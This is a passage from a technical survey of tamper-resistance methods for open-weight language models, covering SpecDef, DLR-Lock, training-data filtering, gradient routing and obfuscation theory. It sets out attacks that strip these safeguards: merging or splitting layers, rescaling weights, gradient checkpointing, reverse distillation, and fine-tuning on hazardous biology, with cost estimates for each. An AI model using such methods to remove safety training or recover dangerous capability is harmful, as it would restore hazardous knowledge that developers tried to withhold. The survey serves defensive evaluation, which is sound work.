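The first theorem shows that a developer can increase the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. It assumes a standard feed-forward network, in which the input data has a maximum size and the activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between matrices) don't amplify signals. Under these assumptions, the data and the activation functions can add only a limited amount of curvature.

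The second theorem gives the price of undoing the change. Suppose a network has n weight matrices and the largest singular value among them is M. An attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

by inserting at most (k − 1)n extra layers, and the model's outputs stay the same. This works because a single layer that stretches its input a millionfold has the same effect as three layers in a row that each stretch it a hundredfold.

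Suppose an attacker can train comfortably once the largest singular value is down to 100. If M is one million, k = 3 is enough. If the developer raises M to one trillion, the attacker needs k = 6. For a network with 32 matrices, this increases the maximum number of extra layers from 64 to 160. The developer can't keep raising M indefinitely, because the standard 32-bit format for numbers stops at about 3 × 10³⁸. Even if M were 10³⁸, the attacker would need only k = 19.

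The team tested this attack on the Llama model with one layer enlarged. The table shows how many steps the attacker needed to reach about 60% on WMDP-Bio. Without SpecDef, the same attack took 80 steps.

| Layers the attacker added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | model ruined | model ruined | model ruined |
| 1 | 130 steps | model ruined | model ruined |
| 2 | 80 steps | 100 steps | model ruined |
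| 3 | 30 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps |

Undoing SpecDef took more work when it was applied to every layer of a model, because moderately large singular values compound from one layer to the next. In a test on a small model with 360 million weights, SpecDef itself increased the number of weights to 876 million. The attacker then had to make the model about 4 times larger for α = 100,000, 6 times for α = 1 million and 10 times for α = 10 million. In the one case with detailed measurements, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

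### Why this fails the standard

The security standard for released weights assumes that the attacker knows the method and uses the attack that takes the least compute. Against SpecDef as published, that attack is to merge the layers, so the locking factor κ is close to 1. A disguised version of SpecDef would slow the attacker more, but in the measured case each step took less than three times as long.

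The more basic problem is that the attacker's work grows too slowly. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, whereas in the example above the developer has to multiply M by 100 just to make the attacker add one more layer per matrix. The attacker also has to do this work only once. Even a delay may not be enough. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six other defences in *A Few Steps Further* by training for longer, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release.

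Rosati and colleagues conclude that every safeguard that works by maximising training time is vulnerable to their attack. Their first theorem is somewhat narrower, because it rules out only unlimited control over the curvature. It does not rule out a fixed slowdown, say by a factor of 50, that comes from something other than the size of the weights. An architecture with parts that amplify signals without limit would also fall outside the theorem, though they expect it would have to be very exotic.

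Defenses that leave the curvature unchanged seem more promising. A developer could make each training step take more computation, start the attacker further from the weights they want, or withhold something that training requires. The team also suggests making SpecDef slow training only on certain kinds of data. This would help honest users, but it probably wouldn't stop an attacker from undoing the change to the weights.

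### Symmetry, barrier and penalty locks

Sakamoto and colleagues sort earlier ways of locking a model into three types and find a basic problem with each.

Symmetry locks replace the weights with different ones that produce the same outputs. The rescaled toy network is an example, and the 2026 version of SpecDef is effectively another. A developer can also insert a matrix between two layers and cancel it with its inverse. The known transformations are all simple enough for an informed attacker to reverse. In the matrix example, the attacker can multiply the two layers together and split the product in a standard way that doesn't depend on what the developer inserted.

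Barrier locks add a component that makes gradients vanish or explode as they pass through it. An attacker can remove a separate component, so the developer has to blend the barrier into layers the model needs, which means learning it through training. But training usually produces smooth functions with well-behaved gradients. A barrier that is well hidden and strong enough to stop an attacker also makes it harder to preserve the model's quality.

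To make a penalty lock, a developer uses gradient descent to search for weights that keep the model accurate but make further gradient descent, and so fine-tuning, work badly. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, with 29 penalty strengths and three step sizes. They estimated the difficulty of fine-tuning from the distance from the original weights and the sharpness of the curvature. No run scored high on either measure while keeping the network's outputs the same, although simple rescaling shows that such weights exist. Results from a tiny network can't settle the question for large models, but training against simulated tampering involves a similar search and has had similar trouble.

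### DLR-Lock

DLR-Lock exploits a difference between running a model and training it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and blocks called MLPs. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, while MLPs process each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces every MLP with a much deeper and narrower network that produces nearly the same output.

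In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, each of the 28 MLPs has about 9.4 million weights in three large matrices. DLR-Lock replaces each one with a chain of 141 thin layers that has about the same number of weights in total. A thin layer takes the 1,024 numbers that represent a token, compresses them to 32, expands the result back to 1,024 and adds it to what came in:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + aᵢ · Uᵢ σ(Vᵢ · norm(hᵢ))

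Here the matrix V compresses, the matrix U expands, σ is an activation function, a is a learned scale, and norm adjusts the overall size of the numbers. V and U together have only 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 weights.

During inference, the model can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Training has to store every layer's activations because backpropagation uses them to compute gradients. Each thin layer adds about three sets of 1,024 values, so a chain of 141 layers requires storing about 433,000 values per token, whereas an original MLP requires only a small multiple of 3,072. The increase is proportional to the width divided by the bottleneck, which is 1,024/32 = 32 in this model.

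Freezing the thin layers and training only the rest of the model doesn't avoid the problem, because gradients still have to pass through the frozen layers. Training still needs about one set of 1,024 numbers per layer, down from three.

With so much to store, a chip can process fewer tokens at once, and training uses it less efficiently. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that κ grows in proportion to the same ratio of 32, but only if the attacker stores everything. An attacker can get around the memory barrier by storing some of the numbers and recomputing the others when needed, a standard technique called gradient checkpointing that raises the amount of arithmetic by about a third. Without checkpointing, the locked model didn't fit on an 80-gigabyte chip during training. With checkpointing, training it took 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 gigabytes the original model took without it.

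The thin layers still slow the model down because they have to run one after another. A special program speeds up ordinary use by keeping a token's intermediate values on the chip through all of these layers. Training benefits less because it has to write out each layer's values and read them back later.

### What the lock does to the model

The developer builds the lock by distillation in two phases. First, the developer trains each thin chain separately for 500,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of the MLP it will replace. Small errors in the 28 chains add up, so the assembled model is noticeably worse than the original. The developer then trains all the chains together for another 100,000 steps, so that the locked model assigns nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original. The attention layers stay fixed.

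On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B scored 40.3% before locking, 31.1% after the first phase and 36.8% after the second. Larger models lost more:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 58.1% |

A loss of 15 points is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the model stay nearly as good as before. Sakamoto and colleagues offer two explanations. They used the same amount of data in the second phase for every model size, and they didn't have Qwen3's original training text. When they trained their own models and then locked them using the same text, scores on general tests fell by at most 2.9 points. But these models scored at about chance on MMLU even before locking, so the result doesn't establish whether a capable model would keep its knowledge.

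Locked models are also slower to use, even with the special program. The locked 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 5.9 times as long as the original to read a 128-token prompt, and 1.2 times as long to read one of about 33,000 tokens.

### How much harder training becomes

To measure the lock's strength, the team fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia articles. The locked model needed 4.8 times as much text to reach its best result as the unlocked model needed to do equally well. Checkpointing adds a third more arithmetic, which brings the total to 6.4 times the computation. With unoptimized code, the locked model took 109 times as many GPU-hours. It did not match the unlocked model's best result at any step size the team tried.

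The factor of 109 overstates how much the lock would slow a competent attacker's fine-tuning. A training step on the locked model took 24 times as long as on the original in unoptimized code, but only 5.3 times as long once the team had applied a standard compiler to both. Multiplying 5.3 by 4.8, for the extra text the locked model needs, gives a κ of about 25, or a little under five bits. Even the 6.4 is a minimum only for the attacks the team tried, and someone with a better training recipe for this unusual architecture might need less text.

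The lock's strength also depends on the task. This table compares the locked and unlocked versions of the 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained from scratch.

| Fine-tuning data | Training text needed, relative to unlocked | GPU time, unoptimized |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.4 times | 40 times |
| Harmful answers | 1.9 times | 17 times |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6 times | 28 times |
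| Computer code | 1.6 times | 27 times |
| Following instructions | 1.5 times | 17 times |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.9 times | 15 times |

The first column of figures gives the amount of text needed to reach the same result. For harmful answers and instructions, the time column compares how long each model took to reach its own best result. The method that gave a factor of 6.4 on Wikipedia gave about 2.5 on harmful answers. The test measured only how well the model predicted harmful text, not how harmful its own answers became.

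The locked model needed no more data than the unlocked one to learn to classify sentiment. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already distinguishes positive from negative sentences, so fine-tuning has little to change beyond the final output. The same may be true of removing refusals, since a model with refusal training still has the knowledge that an attacker wants. An attacker could also edit out the refusals directly, as Kuo and colleagues did with SEAM and TAR. This requires running the model but not training it, so DLR-Lock probably does little to prevent it.

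It is also unclear why the locked model needs more text. The team locked one of their models with chains of different lengths, from 142 layers down to a single layer with the same number of weights. All the versions resisted fine-tuning equally well for a given amount of text. Depth makes each step slower, but the need for more text seems to come from replacing the MLPs with a different design. The theory behind DLR-Lock doesn't predict how large this effect should be, or whether a better recipe would remove it.

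### Recovering an unlocked model

An attacker can also reverse the locking process by training ordinary MLPs to imitate the thin chains. None of the lock's defences applies, because the attacker only has to run the locked model, and its designers made it run with as little compute as they could.

Among the versions of this attack that got the best results on Qwen3-0.6B, the one that used the least compute took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, about 1.2 times the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ used to lock the model. The recovered model was still improving when the runs ended, so a full recovery would take more compute. But this was the first attempt at the attack, and later attackers may find more efficient versions. Judging by the team's timings for single steps, the attack would take roughly a day on one H100 chip, which rents for a few dollars an hour. Both the attack and the locking would cost more for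 a larger model.

The developer's private training data gives some extra protection, since attacking without it makes recovery less efficient, though still possible. After the same amount of computation, the recovered model's perplexity was 15.2 when the team attacked with the text used for locking, and 15.7 or 16.1 when they used ordinary web text, depending on how clean that text was.

Reverse distillation takes about 50 times as much computation as an ordinary fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps, so it makes little sense for an attacker with a single task. Fine-tuning the locked model for 5,000 steps takes as much computation as about 1.3 ordinary runs, while an unlocked model can reach the same result in about a fifth of a run. Reverse distillation therefore saves a little over one run per task, which makes up for the initial computation after about 45 tasks. A group of attackers could easily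 have that many. Once one of them publishes the recovered model, anyone can fine-tune it with the normal amount of computation.

### The burden on honest users

By definition, locking a model makes fine-tuning more expensive for honest users too. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that people can still run the model on their own hardware, inspect it and build on it. However, inspection methods that rely on gradients would also become more expensive.

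The burden could also fall mainly on people who follow the rules. Once somebody shares an unlocked copy, attackers can use it, while a company that respects the licence has to keep working with the locked one. The developer could fine-tune its original weights for approved customers, but it would have to lock each adapted model again before handing it over. Customers would also have to send the developer their data, which many of them chose an open-weight model to avoid.

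## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

SpecDef and DLR-Lock leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to make it resource-intensive to use. Data filtering keeps that knowledge out of the model, so an attacker has to supply it.

Suppose a model has learned the capitals of a hundred countries, and its developer then trains it to answer "I don't know" when asked for one. An attacker who fine-tunes it on fifty of the right answers will probably recover many of the other fifty too, because the model still stores them, as Xiao and colleagues found with hazardous biology. If the model had never read about any capitals, the same fifty examples would teach it only those fifty.

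Filtering is also consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker who studies the filter learns which subjects the model wasn't trained on but finds no hidden mechanism to switch off.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering. The team trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included much more science and many more worked instructions. The team trained one model on all the data and, for the others, tried to remove the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests.

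The first stage of the filter was a keyword blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 papers on the hazardous subjects, and a second round of checks cut the list to 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to discard. Building the filter and running it on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

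In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the later material. In a milder version, the classifier reviewed the later material and removed 5.0% of it.

The blocklist is imprecise and includes terms as general as "bioinformatics". In a test set where about a third of the documents were hazardous, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the open web, so harmless ones probably made up an even larger share of what the strict filter removed.

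The team also found that some WMDP-Bio questions can be answered correctly without reading the question. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported results on the remaining 868 questions. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other options.

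| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, 868 harder questions | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

Filtering lowered the second score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, without visibly harming general ability. But the unfiltered model didn't know much hazardous biology to begin with, scoring 53% on the full set of questions, compared with 72% for a Llama model of similar size.

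### What the filtered models withstood

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 biology papers in two passes. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering therefore looks better suited to honest users who want to adapt a model without accidentally weakening its safeguards.

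One attack, which manipulated the model's internal activity, raised scores on the multiple-choice questions more than expected, but it did not raise them when the model rated each answer separately. The team suspects that the attack relied on general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. The researchers expect good training material to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of 2025, Casper called the result a proof of concept and said that filtering accurately at scale is very hard.

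Besides leaving out dangerous knowledge, the team tried teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed these into the last stage of training. This slowed the attacker slightly on multiple-choice questions but often raised the model's score on the other tests. The team suggests that even false biology may have made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

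### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering information out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

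How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when a model can search through hundreds of papers, compare their methods and explain them to a beginner, which this test didn't measure.

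### The same models under a different attack

Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in their February 2026 comparison, in which the attacker trains on WMDP-Bio questions instead of papers. The model started at 41% and, at the largest step size, passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. At the next largest step size, it had reached only 48% when the attack ended after 510 steps.

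This is far fewer than 10,000 steps, but the two attacks had different goals. The 60% target was higher than the unfiltered model's score at release, and the February test used all the questions, including those that a model can answer from the options alone. The 126 steps also aren't directly comparable to the 20 to 66 that other safeguards lasted, since those were on Llama models with different training. The comparison didn't include the unfiltered version of the same model, so it gives no locking factor for filtering.

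### What mutual information can and can't promise

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the reasoning behind filtering and unlearning, which is that a model without the hazardous information must be slow to retrain. They define information as mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If Y is the answer to a question and Z is the model's representation of that question, then

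I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the representation. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, H(Y) is one bit. If the representation settles the answer, the mutual information is also one bit. If it is zero, no probe can extract anything about the answer, however good the probe is.

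Perfect unlearning would make this quantity zero, whereas perfect filtering makes the mutual information between the trained weights and the hazardous documents zero. If the developer trains only on safe documents chosen independently of the hazardous ones, an adversary can't learn anything from the weights about which hazardous documents were left out.

A model with a single weight *a* shows why neither zero guarantees slow recovery. Its input x is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, the right answer is x itself, and the model's output is *a*·x. The developer releases it with *a* = 0. The output is then always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The attacker's error on every example is

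½(*a* − 1)²

and its gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 raises *a* to 1, and the model is right every time. The example works for filtering too: *a* could be a weight that safe documents never affected, while other weights learned everything useful.

Any guarantee based only on mutual information must give the same minimum number of updates needed for recovery for every model where mutual information is zero. Since this model recovers in one update, that minimum can't be higher than one.

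Zero information doesn't imply fast recovery, either. Suppose the output is *a*·*b*·x. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one update is again enough. The mutual information is the same if both weights are 0, but then both gradients are also 0 and gradient descent never changes them.

Conversely, information can stay in the weights while the behaviour fades. Suppose a model's only weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway toward that example's label. A hazardous example has the label +1 or −1, and harmless ones have the label 0. The weight ends at ±0.5 if the hazardous example comes last, and at ±0.0625 if three harmless ones follow it. In both cases its sign matches the hazardous label, so both models contain the full one bit. But an attacker using the same step size needs two updates to bring the squared error (halved, as above) below 0.01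 in the first model, and three in the second.

Rosati and colleagues tested the zero-information case on a language model with 160 million weights. They froze the model and attached a new output section that gave the same output for every news article, so the output contained no information about the article's topic. In a typical run, one update to that section was enough to sort articles into four topics with at least 70% accuracy. When they made the section's internal numbers 50 times smaller, reaching that accuracy took about 300 updates, and with slightly smaller numbers still, no run reached it within 500. All these versions started with zero information, and an attacker could restore the original speed by changing the step size. The new section had very little to learn because the frozen model already represented the articles in a way that made the topics easy to separate.

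Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still slow attackers in practice. They describe the result as a limit on what information alone can certify.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Their second result is more damaging to *Deep Ignorance*, because they obtained it on the original models. They fine-tuned the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 100 others. They then repeated the attack after rescaling the attention layers, a reparameterization that took one pass over some of the weights and needed no data.

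| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The first column of figures gives the median of three runs, and the others give averages after 293 updates. The rescaled filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning made that model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance after accounting for such changes.

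The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the team sped up only the filtered model. If the same rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model, filtering regains some of its advantage.

The scores on other questions also still differed, though rescaling cut the gap from nearly 15 points to six. With only three runs and 100 test questions, a single score has a standard error of about five points, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance.

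It is also unclear how much biology the attack taught either model. The test included the questions that models can answer from the options alone, which make up 32% of the full set. Suppose fine-tuning taught the filtered model to answer all of those correctly but taught it no biology, so that it still scored 35% on the rest. Its total would be about 55%, and it scored 54.0%. The same calculation for the unfiltered model gives 61%, and it scored 60.0%. The match may be a coincidence, but the scores are what one would expect if the attack had taught the models only how to take the test. Repeating the experiment on the 868 harder questions would help settle this.

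The February result has the same weakness, though learning the shortcuts would not quite be enough to reach 60%. Both experiments still show that a filtered model's resistance depends heavily on the attack. The 10,000-step result came from a single step size and the weights as released, so it can't support a general claim about attackers who tailor their method to the model.

### How much text an attacker needs

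Two other teams measured how much text it takes to undo filtering, and their answers differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles. They then fine-tuned the filtered model until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered one. This took 85 million tokens of biology, or 92 million if they had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had learned biology and then been made to unlearn it needed only 13 million. Wikipedia's biology articles came to about 137 million tokens, so an attacker would need more than 60% as much biology text as the filter had removed, which is close to teaching the subject from the beginning.

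In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of a collection of educational web pages, removing a fifth of the text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on papers from the medical database PubMed a model trained on the remaining text needed to match an unfiltered model's error on other PubMed papers. A filtered model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

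One short book is too little text to teach medicine, so the second measure probably reflects something other than medical knowledge. The unfiltered model had learned medicine mostly from web pages, while the attacker trained on the same kind of paper that the test used, so much of the improvement may have come from adapting to the style of those papers. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the kind of article that the test used, so adapting to the style would have given the attacker little advantage. Lower error on a kind of text is a poor substitute for testing whether the model can answer questions or help with a task.

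### Adding suppression to filtering

Once every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi also took a step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. For the largest model, this raised the number of tokens an attacker needed from 100,000 to 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 150,000.

A third method, from Rathi and Radford (2026), removes only individual medical words from documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, it raised the requirement to 230,000 tokens. When they continued the attack well after the error had recovered, suppression lost its advantage over this method on medical questions.

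Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's training data. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that the developer wanted to keep. The factor of 20 is larger than anything in the February comparison, but it comes from one kind of attack, measured by error on text. Nobody in that experiment tried to reparameterize the model before attacking it.

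### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

Filtering comes too late for a developer who has already trained a model. Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to get a similar result by unlearning the hazardous material in the existing model and then training a new one to imitate its outputs. The old model may still have the knowledge in its weights, but the new model learns only from the old one's outputs.

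According to O'Brien and colleagues, this suppression was also robust, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 500 million weights and against attacks of up to 500 steps. Distillation costs the developer roughly as much as a second training run. If the unlearned model still answers some hazardous questions, the new model can learn those answers from it.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

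Filters miss some hazardous documents and discard some harmless ones. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to reduce the damage from both errors by training the model on everything but controlling where it stores what it learns. The developer sets aside some of the weights for the hazardous subject, trains the model so that documents on that subject mainly update those weights, and deletes them before release.

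Shilov and colleagues improved on this with a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It treats three groups of documents differently:

- Documents that are clearly hazardous can change only the reserved weights.
- For some of the documents that are clearly harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining documents train the whole model as usual.

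The method depends on the reserved weights also capturing what the model learns from hazardous documents in the last group, which the filter missed. Once these weights have begun to specialise, they respond most strongly to such documents and store most of what the model learns from them. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

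In the Wikipedia experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of 4,096 units in each MLP. Removing it made the model worse at biology than either filter did, and recovery took 92 million tokens, the same as with the stricter filter. The model also kept more of its medicine and chemistry than with the stricter filter, but training needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

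The developer can also keep the complete version and offer it to vetted researchers on a hosted service. The public model runs without the deleted weights, but an attacker who can't get them can still train new ones. Shilov and colleagues expect the public version to understand hazardous text in its prompt, as filtered models do.

More recent work applies the idea to mixtures of experts, a common design for large models in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts such a model so that hazardous text changes only the routers and a set of designated experts, which the developer can then remove. General text trains the original experts while the designated ones are switched off. The original experts may already contain hazardous knowledge, and the method relies on this knowledge fading as training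 continues. That makes it closer to unlearning than to filtering, and it would need the same tests for leftover knowledge as unlearning does.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to unwanted behaviour that a model learns during reinforcement learning. Its experiments used models with up to 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work. They show that the technique can run on much larger models, but they don't test whether an attacker can restore hazardous knowledge.

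### Facts, habits and general skills

Filtering seems to work best against precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these with propensities, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. A model can insult someone using words it learned from polite text, so removing abusive pages doesn't remove the ability.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two of another team's models, each with 1.7 billion weights. One had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. This filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance. The researchers who built such models had suggested that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of behavioural tendencies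 but not of scientific knowledge.

General skills are harder to filter out. Writing malware takes the same programming, networking and debugging skills as other software engineering, so removing them would mean removing the model's ability to program. A developer could filter out published attack code and descriptions of particular weaknesses, but a strong programming model could work out much of this from ordinary documentation, or find new weaknesses by reading a program. Filtering would therefore do little to prevent the kind of cyberattack ability that GLM-5.3 already has, except where an attack depends on an obscure fact.

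Biology has a milder version of this problem, because permitted science can support conclusions that the filter was meant to exclude. Rosati and colleagues point out that zero mutual information with the hazardous documents doesn't limit what a model can infer from the safe ones. In one of their experiments, a small language model that had never been trained to tell world news from business news learned to do so in about 75 updates, while a network with random weights, and so no general training, hadn't learned it after 1,000. A model that had learned the skill and then had it removed took about 252 updates, so in this case removing the skill delayed learning longer than never teaching it. The two models weren't equally good at other tasks, and sorting news is far easier than virology. Still, if a skill follows easily from what a model already knows, leaving examples of it out of the training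 data won't delay an attacker for long.

The best details to filter out are therefore those that are hard to deduce, such as the result of a particular experiment or a step that works for reasons nobody would guess. A vaccine laboratory may need these details too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. With open weights, honest users would have to assemble that material themselves, as an attacker would.

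### What larger models change

The largest model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, about a hundredth the size of the biggest open-weight models. Several leading developers say that they filter hazardous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

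Larger models train on more documents, so a filter with the same error rate lets through more hazardous ones. If a collection contains a million hazardous documents and the filter misses 2%, the model trains on 20,000 of them. With ten times as much data, it trains on 200,000. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which would mean larger models need more accurate filters.

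Their own method showed the opposite trend. As models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, the share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model fell steadily. Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppression during training worked better in larger models. The text needed to undo it rose from 390,000 tokens in their smallest model to 2.09 million in their largest, which was about nine times the size. With filtering alone, the amount needed fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens. Extending any of these trends to a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be a guess.

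Larger models are also better at using information in their prompts. An adversary may not need to fine-tune a filtered model that has a search tool and room for many papers in its prompt. A model that reasons better can work out more of the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data.

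## Adding a secret: obfuscation, keyed models and secure hardware

Filtering needs no secret because the dangerous knowledge is missing from the model. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the attacker has everything needed to use it, and Kerckhoffs's principle suggests giving the design a key. None of the safeguards discussed so far has a useful key. For example, DLR-Lock's developer can keep some training text private, but an attacker can manage without it.

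The most ambitious way to add a secret is to scramble the whole program so that nobody can separate its parts. A developer could also hold back some of the weights, keep part of the model on a server, encrypt it, or lock it inside a chip. Each of these gives up some of the openness that makes open-weight models useful.

### The virtual black box

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still runs but nobody can usefully read its workings. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined the ideal version, which they called a virtual black box. Whatever someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also compute by sending inputs to a sealed copy and reading the outputs. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A who receives the obfuscated program O(P), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only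 query P, such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S(queries to P) = 1]| ≤ a negligible function of the length of P

The 1 stands for a "yes" to some question about the program, so the definition asks only that obfuscation hide single yes-or-no facts.

This would be close to ideal for released weights. The holder would be in the same position as a customer of a hosted model, except that nobody would monitor them.

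Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Their argument uses two small programs and two random 128-bit secrets, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

Someone who can only query sealed copies of C and D has to guess α to see C output anything but 0, and each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. They can't get D to output 1 either, because they would have to write a program that turns α into β. To them, C looks the same as a program Z that always outputs 0.

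Someone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can run D on it, and D outputs 1 for C and 0 for Z. The code therefore reveals a fact that no feasible number of queries would. Better scrambling doesn't help, because this attacker only runs the code and never tries to read it. Merging C and D into a single program, with an extra input that selects between them, completes the argument. Circuits need more work because they accept only inputs of a fixed size, so D can't accept a description of a circuit larger than itself. The full proof solves this problem with encryption, so it assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

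Barak and colleagues admit that their example is somewhat contrived, and a developer needs to obfuscate only one model, not every possible program. But they extended their impossibility result to obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately. Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, it also applies to threshold circuits of constant depth. These are essentially shallow neural networks, because each gate adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The result therefore covers neural networks as a class, though it doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular one.

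### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested weaker definitions that their proof leaves open. One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), has become the main goal of the field. Take any two programs C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output for every input. For every efficient test T, iO requires that

|Pr[T(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

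where λ is the security parameter and negl is a negligible function. For example, nobody could tell whether an obfuscated program had originally computed (x + 1)² or x² + 2x + 1. But iO doesn't promise to hide any particular thing. If every program for some task has to display a password, the obfuscated one will display it too.

Suppose that a model R has hazardous knowledge but refuses all hazardous questions, and that a program F of the same size lacks the knowledge but gives exactly the same output as R for every input. If both were obfuscated with iO, nobody could tell them apart. An efficient attack that extracted correct hazardous answers from the obfuscated R would therefore have to work equally well on the obfuscated F, provided that the attacker could check the answers. Undoing R's refusals would be as hard as extracting the answers from a program that lacks the knowledge.

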